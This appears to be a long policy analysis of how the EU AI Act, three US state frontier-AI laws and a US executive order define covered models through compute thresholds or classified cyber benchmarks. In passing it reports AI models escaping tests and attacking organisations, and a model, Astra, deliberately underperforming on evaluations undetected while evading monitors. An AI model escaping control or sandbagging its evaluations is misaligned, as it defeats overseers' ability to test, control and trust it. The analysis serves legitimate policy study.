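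Model B, which a small company distilled from A, took only 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, but the company must also count the operations used to generate the training data with A. If A generated all of it, the total is 2.1 × 10^25 and the law presumes that B has high-impact capabilities. The total crosses the threshold once A has generated about 3.7 trillion tokens, a quarter of B's training data. If the same data had already been public, none of the compute used to generate it would count, and B would be below the threshold with the same capabilities.

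B's maker may struggle to do this calculation, because the compute needed to generate each token depends on A's number of active parameters, which a developer that keeps its model private may not publish. The maker can use approximations, but the guidelines still expect an estimate that it believes to be accurate within 30 percent. A's own developer would not face this difficulty if it made B, because the Commission treats later versions by the same developer as part of the original model. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge makes a similar point about smaller variants of large models. Even if B is below the threshold, the Commission can still designate it as a model with systemic risk.

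For model C, the second company's fine-tuning took 2 × 10^25 operations. A third of A's training compute is

1.2 × 10^26 ÷ 3 = 4 × 10^25

so the company has used half the amount that would make it responsible. It would reach that amount with about 13.3 trillion tokens of new data.

If A's developer has kept its training compute secret and the company can't estimate it, the threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24. C's fine-tuning used more than six times that amount, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for its modification. The company has trained the same model on the same data as before, and its duties differ only because A's developer chose not to publish its compute. This rule protects the public when nobody can tell how large a change is, but it is hard on the company, which can't make A's developer disclose anything. If the company fine-tunes A on the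 developer's servers and never controls the parameters, it may not count as the one who modified the model. The Commission would decide that case by case.

If the company stays under a third, A's developer still seems to be responsible for foreseeing what the fine-tuning might do. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly by arguing that an original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger changes. California's staff had doubted that a developer could foresee the effects of even very small ones.

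### An ageing threshold

The EU's legislators settled on the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in 2023, when few models had come near it. By May 2026 more than 30 models had passed it, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI, reported in Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data*. It remains unclear which developers have notified the Commission and whether any has contested the presumption.

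France and Germany want a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. In July 2025 the Commission was preparing to brief member states on an update (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). It can change the threshold through a delegated act (a regulation it adopts itself under powers the law gives it) without reopening the Act. But in April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, and tens of further models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), and no change seems imminent.

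An outdated threshold does less harm here than it would in a law where the number is final, because the developer of an ordinary model that crosses it can show that better models exist. This still takes time from the developer and from the Commission's staff, who are scarce. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. If most of the developers above the threshold filed arguments, these officials could spend much of their time reviewing unremarkable models.

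Raising the threshold to 10^26 would relieve them, but developers of capable models just below it would no longer have to notify the Commission, which would have to find those models itself. With such a small staff, the Commission is probably better off receiving too many notifications than too few. Reviewing the threshold on a regular schedule would help more than any single increase, because developers could plan for the reviews.

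### High-risk uses and the postponed deadline

The Act also has a separate category of high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Legislators set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most of the duties in this category before anyone had written the criteria. In November 2025 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and it proposed a delay. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that standards, specifications and guidelines had to be ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Draft guidelines on classification followed in 2026, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* describes. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It moved the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built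 into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The dates for general-purpose models stayed the same. Companies that had prepared for the original high-risk deadline had done so without knowing whether it would hold or exactly what it would require.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its new powers just after a serious incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic also disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

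The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). One set covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Another went to companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, so the AI Office must have had at least a working list of these developers.

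In September a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

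A regulator in that position relies heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify figures for compute and test results. Their complaint applies to both the start and the end of the EU's process, because the developer supplies the compute estimate that starts it and much of the evidence that would end it.

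By early December the Commission had sent only requests for information. It planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

Those proceedings could depend on whether the Act covers models still in testing, which no compute threshold determines. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that models still in testing are therefore exempt. A Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

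The Commission's guidelines give some support to each side. They define placing a model on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, and a company whose model breaks out of a test hasn't supplied it to anyone. But under the same guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its main training run, and developers of models with systemic risk are expected to assess the dangers from then on. The official's reading makes sense as policy, because an escaped model can do damage whether or not it is for sale. Under that reading, though, a developer might not learn that the Act covers its test until the test has gone wrong.

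## State laws in force: California, New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature had passed its own frontier-AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to replace most of it with California's text. They passed the replacement in March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in early July 2026. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

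The three current laws require developers to publish how they manage risks, follow what they publish and report serious incidents. None of them contains SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

### Who has duties

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started a training run meant to be that large, is a frontier developer. The strictest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company can therefore work out which category it will fall into before it starts training, based on its planned compute and its revenue.

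New York's amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) and Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), use nearly the same definitions as California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scope of the California and New York laws identical, except that New York exempts academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated in the state.

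| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
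| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a short report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. But the penalties in the table apply only to large frontier developers, so a small company that misjudges its duties risks little under these laws.

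### Catastrophic risks and reportable incidents

All three laws define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. This definition is more precise than the one in SB 1047, which set no number for "mass casualties," but it doesn't specify how likely a harm must be before the risk is material. That omission matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because the three laws don't make a model's release depend on whether a risk is material.

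The duty to report incidents is harder to apply. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke this

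Stealing a frontier model's parameters doesn't trigger the first of these until someone is hurt. The third doesn't make clear whether the harm has to reach 50 casualties or $1 billion. One could argue that any harm counts if the model posed a risk of that size.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. If nobody was hurt, whether California required OpenAI to report the escape would depend on that reading, or on whether the models had deceived OpenAI and what the test was for. A developer could reasonably conclude that the law didn't require a report.

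SB 53 defines the same term differently in its chapter protecting employees who raise concerns. There, the term applies to any foundation model, and a theft of parameters counts even if it damages only property.

The deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from when a developer discovers an incident, while the 72 hours in New York and Illinois can start once a developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. A company that suspects an incident but hasn't confirmed it could have to report it in New York while California's law still gives it time to investigate.

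### Companies write their own standard

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does if they could, how it uses outside testers and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The laws don't prescribe how a company handles each subject, but a company that breaks its own framework can owe a penalty.

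Developers now set the risk limit themselves, in advance and in as much technical detail as they like. This addresses CalChamber's main complaint about SB 1047, that developers couldn't tell how much risk was too much. In Kaplow's terms, a developer's framework can work as a rule even though the legislature hasn't had to find out what the rule should be.

The drawback is that companies can make vague promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until two outside laboratories have tested its safeguards, and another promises to weigh risks and benefits before each release. If both release such a model after one outside test, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. This gives the first company a legal reason to promise less.

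An attorney general could respond that the second company's framework is too thin to comply, because a framework has to describe thresholds and safeguards. New York's legislators strengthened that argument a little. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that they got Hochul to accept a requirement that a company describe in detail how it "handles" each risk. California's law requires a company to describe only how it "approaches" them.

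Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. They have 30 days to publish a material change and justify it. California doesn't require them to publish it before it takes effect, so outsiders could be judging a company for up to a month by promises it has already withdrawn.

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires independent safety audits of frontier developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state to do so. The auditor can have no financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor determines whether the company has substantially complied with the law, so a company that makes weak promises and keeps them should pass.

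The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, which suggests that the law's effect will be modest. It mostly stops them from quietly abandoning or misrepresenting their promises. The maximum penalty for a first violation is also small, at 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold.

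### What New York dropped, and why

The original RAISE Act resembled SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The Act prohibited large developers, those that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models, from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm."

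Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This was a fair criticism of the ban on unreasonable risk, but a weaker one of the bill's coverage, which depended mostly on numbers. However, the definition of distillation required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities," which people could dispute.

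The governor proposed replacing nearly all of the bill with text almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The cost floor and the clause on distilled models disappeared with the rest of the original text, so the main reason for dropping them seems to have been consistency with California. Industry wanted that consistency, and Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025) welcomed "clearer expectations" for companies that operate in several states.

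Without the cost floor, the law covers a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations even if cheaper computing brings its cost down to $60 million. Deleting the distillation clause narrowed the law, which no longer covers distilled models.

At the earlier price of one dollar per 10^18 operations, model B cost about $6.3 million, so the original clause would have counted it as a frontier model if its capabilities were similar enough to A's. But the duties applied only to large developers, and B's maker had spent far less than $100 million, so it would have had none. If A's own developer had made B, the clause would have extended the ban on unreasonable risk to cover B as well. A's developer would also have had to describe how it tested whether others could use A to create another dangerous frontier model. The amended Act has no equivalent requirement.

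The sponsors of New York's law had also wanted to identify large developers by how much they spend on computing. City & State points out that many AI companies raise millions or billions from investors while bringing in little revenue, and that Chinese companies tend to have lower revenue. Under the final law, a start-up that spends $2 billion of its investors' money on a training run but has only $100 million in annual revenue doesn't have to publish a framework.

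### The case for counting compute

All three states use training compute to identify frontier models, although the working group that Newsom convened after his veto had warned about such measures. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), calls thresholds "imperfect proxies" that focus on what people can measure, even where they can't fully measure the risk. SB 53's findings cite the report.

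Training compute gives developers advance notice and also indicates how well a model will perform, since a language model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites this relationship and the small number of manufacturers making the necessary chips as reasons why compute is a reasonable proxy for capability.

The main alternative to a compute threshold is to test what a model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, argues that tests can't serve as the primary threshold because they can't account for every danger. Testers may also not know what to look for in a new kind of model. A compute threshold applies even if nobody has thought of the right test, and early enough for a government to intervene during training. The paper acknowledges that the threshold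 will go out of date and suggests that a panel of experts revise it regularly.

### The case against

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028, an eighth of the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's conclusion that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk," because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

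A developer can also build on somebody else's work through distillation or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Pistillo and Villalobos found four techniques for building a model with frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute during inference, when the model answers questions.

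Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and often do better when they reason for longer. Model B needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^14 operations, and one with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as many. The second answer may be much better, but B's training compute is the same in both cases. *Beyond Training* found that none of the compute thresholds it examined, including the EU's, imposes a duty based on inference.

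The state laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, the kind of training that developers use to teach models to reason. But *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that this training can be very efficient, so it may add little to the total compute. The paper recommends a metric that includes inference compute.

Counting inference compute would fix one problem, but legislators would lose the advance notice that made compute attractive. A developer can't know before training how long its customers will let the model reason, and the developer of an open-weight model may never find out. Total inference compute would also reflect a model's popularity as much as its danger, since a model that answers a billion easy questions uses a great deal of it.

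Outsiders have trouble checking even training compute. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that it believes took more than 10^25 operations to train, but it has to estimate many of the figures from benchmark scores because developers don't publish them. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually took 7.9 × 10^24 and so fell below the EU's threshold of 10^25. It estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, a range that includes the American threshold of 10^26.

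SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish how much compute they use, so a member of the public who finds no transparency report for a model may be unable to tell whether the developer broke the law or never had to write one. New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have registered with the state. These lists should help from 2027, but they will omit any company that wrongly thinks it is below the threshold.

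### How many models will exceed the line

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The Center for Data Innovation argues that the threshold has no strong technical basis and will soon cover far more models than intended. The Center relies on Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

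Epoch first estimated the compute of each future year's largest training run from hardware spending, hardware performance per dollar and the length of the run. In its median scenario, the largest run's compute grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the compute of the largest run would be a tenth of the largest run's compute about 18 months later. Epoch then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest one much as they have been since 2010, with a few near the top and many far below. Finally, it assumed that the number of notable models released annually would grow by 18 percent a year, drew samples from the resulting distribution and counted the models above the compute threshold.

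Epoch's May 2025 projection depends heavily on investment and on how many companies can keep up with the leader. Its conservative scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while its aggressive scenario has about 80 and 528. In Epoch's list of models, which runs to about mid-2025, only xAI's Grok-3, the first to cross that threshold, and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26.

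These figures leave out models that didn't meet Epoch's criteria for being notable. They also count a model and its later versions once if the developer did only one large training run. The state laws require a new report for every "substantially modified version," and each company decides in its framework what counts as substantial. The number of reports could therefore be much higher than the projected number of models.

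Still, this growth is a smaller problem for these laws than the Center for Data Innovation suggests. A company needs only one framework however many models it trains, and a developer with less than $500 million in revenue needs none. Developers can include the report on an additional harmless model in the documentation they usually publish anyway. If the laws required audits or government approval for each model, complying for 200 models would be a serious burden.

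Failing to cover a dangerous model is the worse error. The Center wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That definition could cover efficient and distilled models, but developers might not know until after training whether it applied to their model. A compute threshold seems good enough for deciding who must publish documents. It would be a poor way to decide which models are safe to release, and none of the three states uses it for that.

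### Models A, B and C under the state laws

Training Model A took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier model in all three states. Its maker must publish a framework if the company's revenue exceeds $500 million.

Model B is far below the threshold for a frontier model, even if a state counts the compute that A used to generate B's training data. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

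Model C is harder because all three laws count towards the threshold the compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." C's total is therefore 1.4 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model. This does not settle whether the company that fine-tuned it is a frontier *developer*.

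In California and New York, the second company is probably not a frontier developer. Their definitions cover someone who trains a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the second company itself used only 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The definition could be read to count the original run as well, since it refers back to the clause that includes that run. But that reading would make anyone who spent 60 cents fine-tuning A a frontier developer, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

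The engrossed text of Illinois's SB 315 omits those words and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications," without specifying whose computing power. This makes it easier to argue that the second company is a frontier developer, although the 60-cent example is just as absurd under the Illinois text.

Lawyers have not given companies a firm answer on whether fine-tuning another developer's model makes them frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, but it doesn't include fine-tuning in that list. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to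 assess whether the law covers them. The question matters most to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which would need a framework and could face penalties if covered.

Cooley also warns that later training can take a model over the threshold of 10^26 operations when the original run was below it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer has to comply. If a different company does the reinforcement learning, the model is still over the threshold, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. On the more natural reading of the California and New York laws, nobody has to publish anything about this frontier model because neither company counts as a frontier developer.

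### Who can clarify or change the laws

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could resolve some of these questions. The amended RAISE Act lets the office write rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could clarify how the law applies to a company that fine-tunes another company's model. The office probably couldn't change the 10^26 threshold, which is in the statute. Cooley notes that California's agency has no comparable power to make rules.

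By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how complicated that is to work out and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Only the legislature can act on the recommendations.

The Office of Emergency Services must also produce annual summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, beginning on 1 January 2027. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will depend on these anonymised summaries to learn what developers report. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

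## Executive Order 14409 and its undisclosed threshold

A developer can use its planned training compute and its accounts to work out whether the state laws cover it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, instead relies on a threshold that the public can't see. It directs federal agencies to test how good AI models are at hacking and to compare the results with that threshold. Developers take part voluntarily, and those that do give the government early access to their most capable models.

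### What sections 3 and 5 provide

The Federal Register published the full order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the reviews. The Department of War was to act through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that makes and breaks codes.

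Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process," a secret set of tests, to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities." They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, this refers to the threshold, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) both assume that the NSA also decides whether a particular model has crossed it. That is probably right, since the order assigns that decision to no one else.

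The criterion covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet it. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a developer might learn how its model scored but has no right to that information.

Section 3(b) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets developers ask whether a model under development is covered and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. Developers and the government also choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. The order doesn't define "trusted partner" and gives only the purposes of early access, which are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

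The right to ask partly makes up for the undisclosed threshold. It could work like the rulings companies sometimes request from a tax authority before making a deal. But a benchmark needs a model to test, so a developer can't expect a firm answer until it has done much of the training.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing or approval requirement for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed one without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

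Under Section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable against the government. A developer therefore can't sue under the order if officials wrongly classify its model or keep it waiting for two months. It could still go to court under other laws if the government used another power against it.

### When the 30 days run

The 30 days in the order precede a developer's planned release of a model "to other trusted partners." The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The public gets access after the government and these partners, at a time the order doesn't set. Several news reports, including *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), instead describe the 30 days as a review before public release.

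Suppose a developer gives the government access on 1 March and the review takes the full 30 days. Trusted partners could have the model from 31 March, but the order sets no limit on how long they have it to themselves. Just Security points out that the government and the developer might never agree to release it more widely, so a company planning a launch can't treat 30 days as the longest possible delay. It is also unclear whether the government loses its access after 30 days.

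### The framework of August 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the finished framework comes from reports by the news site Axios, mainly *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Nearly all of that reporting relies on anonymous sources.

| What reporters learned | Who told them |
|---|---|
| The framework was complete by the deadline of 1 August | An unnamed White House official |
| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Several unnamed people briefed on White House meetings |
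| It excludes open-weight models | Several unnamed people briefed on the meetings |
| Officials from several agencies carry out the review | Unnamed sources |
| The government wants models that are as close to release as possible | Unnamed people familiar with the discussions |
| It has no process for reporting incidents publicly | Unnamed sources |
| The administration reviewed OpenAI's Astra model | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on the record |

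The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Asked about the framework, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's unnamed sources.

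Semafor's sources for *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* said the largest developers had not seen the details before that meeting. Both accounts could be true if the companies had seen only an earlier draft. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), even attendees couldn't scan or photograph the document, so they now rely largely on memory.

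Their memories may not help them much because, according to the sources, the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. One told Axios that the government's definition amounts to telling companies "you know what I mean." A person familiar with the briefing also told Nolan (2026) that both terms were undefined (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

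The reported definition also differs from the order. It is broader because national security risks include more than hacking, but narrower because it leaves out open-weight models. Perhaps the framework describes which developers should come forward, and the classified test then determines which models are covered. In that case, a developer would have to interpret a vague phrase before the precise test applied. If the reports are accurate, publishing the framework would end its secrecy but leave much of it vague.

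In June it was doubtful that the government had a criterion to disclose. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued then that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. The framework was supposed to fix this, but by September Axios's sources still listed the definition of a covered model among the unanswered questions.

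The sources were less clear about who can use a model during the review. They told Axios that the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access, and that "employees would be limited" in using it. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, entering the review could interrupt a company's internal work for a month, a substantial burden for a voluntary scheme. The phrase could also refer to government employees, in which case the limit would be an ordinary security measure.

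### Open-weight models

The framework reportedly states that it does not restrict open models after release, which leaves some doubt about whether it restricts open-weight models before release. According to sources cited in *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), officials were considering adding them to the framework later.

The exclusion of open-weight models is odd on security grounds. Developers can't recall an open model after release, so reviewing it beforehand seems more useful than reviewing a closed one. The best open-weight models also tend to be Chinese, and Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a scheme based on cooperation was "never going to be the right tool" for those models. He is right that Moonshot or Alibaba would have little reason to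 hand over a model, but that doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers, who might be willing to.

These developers don't agree on whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review and its delays, but some told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has checked. They were also unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

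### The review of Astra

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it was expanding its safety testing and that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model on 3 September. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the process productive and said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it."

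His statement shows that a leading developer has used the process, but not what officials tested or whether they asked for changes. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

### What the makers of models A, B and C could find out

Suppose model A is closed and among the best models of its time. Its developer was probably at the White House meeting and would expect A to be covered. The developer could ask the government whether A is covered, but it would have spent most of A's $120 million training cost before officials had much to test. If officials said A was covered, the developer might not learn how far A was above the threshold, or which changes would take it below.

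The order has no compute threshold, so model B could be covered even though it took little compute to train. If B picked up A's hacking skills through distillation, it could exceed the NSA's threshold. In principle, this closes the gap that Governor Newsom criticized in SB 1047. But B imitates A and probably isn't quite as good, so it may not be "state-of-the-art," and Axios's sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. B's small maker, which wasn't at the meeting, can't read the definition to check whether B is covered, and the order doesn't name an office it could ask. If B is open-weight, the reported exclusion probably applies.

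If the company that made model C fine-tuned A on computer security data, C could be much better at hacking than A and exceed the threshold even if A didn't. The order doesn't specify whether the company counts as C's developer, or whether a review of A would also cover C. The EU at least lets such a company compare the compute it used for fine-tuning with a set fraction of the compute used to train the original model.

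All three makers could be sure from the order's text that releasing a model without a review would not violate it.

### The case for a classified criterion

According to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy have cited national security and the fact that the framework is changing. The national security argument is strongest for keeping the tests secret, because attackers could learn from the tasks in a cyber benchmark which systems the government considers weak.

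This is a reason to hide the tasks, but a much weaker reason to hide the procedure or the kind of capability that leads to a review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. In *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes its own threshold for "Critical" cyber capability in terms that are useful to developers but give attackers very little information. A model meets the threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

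Tests are also easier to game when developers know the tasks, because they can train their models to fail them, perhaps convincingly. OpenAI found that when it pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. Schools publish the syllabus but keep the exam questions secret, and the NSA could likewise describe what it tests while keeping the tasks secret. Even if the exact threshold is secret, a developer can still make its model look bad at hacking in general.

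The gaming argument is also hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme, since a company that wants to avoid a review can decline one. It has a reason to cheat only if declining would put it at a disadvantage. Officials who rely on this argument therefore come close to conceding that the scheme isn't entirely voluntary.

The third defence is that AI changes too quickly for a published standard to stay accurate. The EU's threshold is ageing in this way, but the EU needs a formal legal act to change it, whereas the NSA director could revise a published threshold as quickly as a secret one. Frequent changes also make it more important for developers to see the current version.

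A better argument for the order is that it measures capability directly. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark that can detect dangerous capabilities is a sturdier basis for reviews than President Biden's 2023 order provided. Government testing out of public view isn't new, either. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models didn't provide for public transparency. But those agreements didn't create a category of covered models with an undisclosed threshold.

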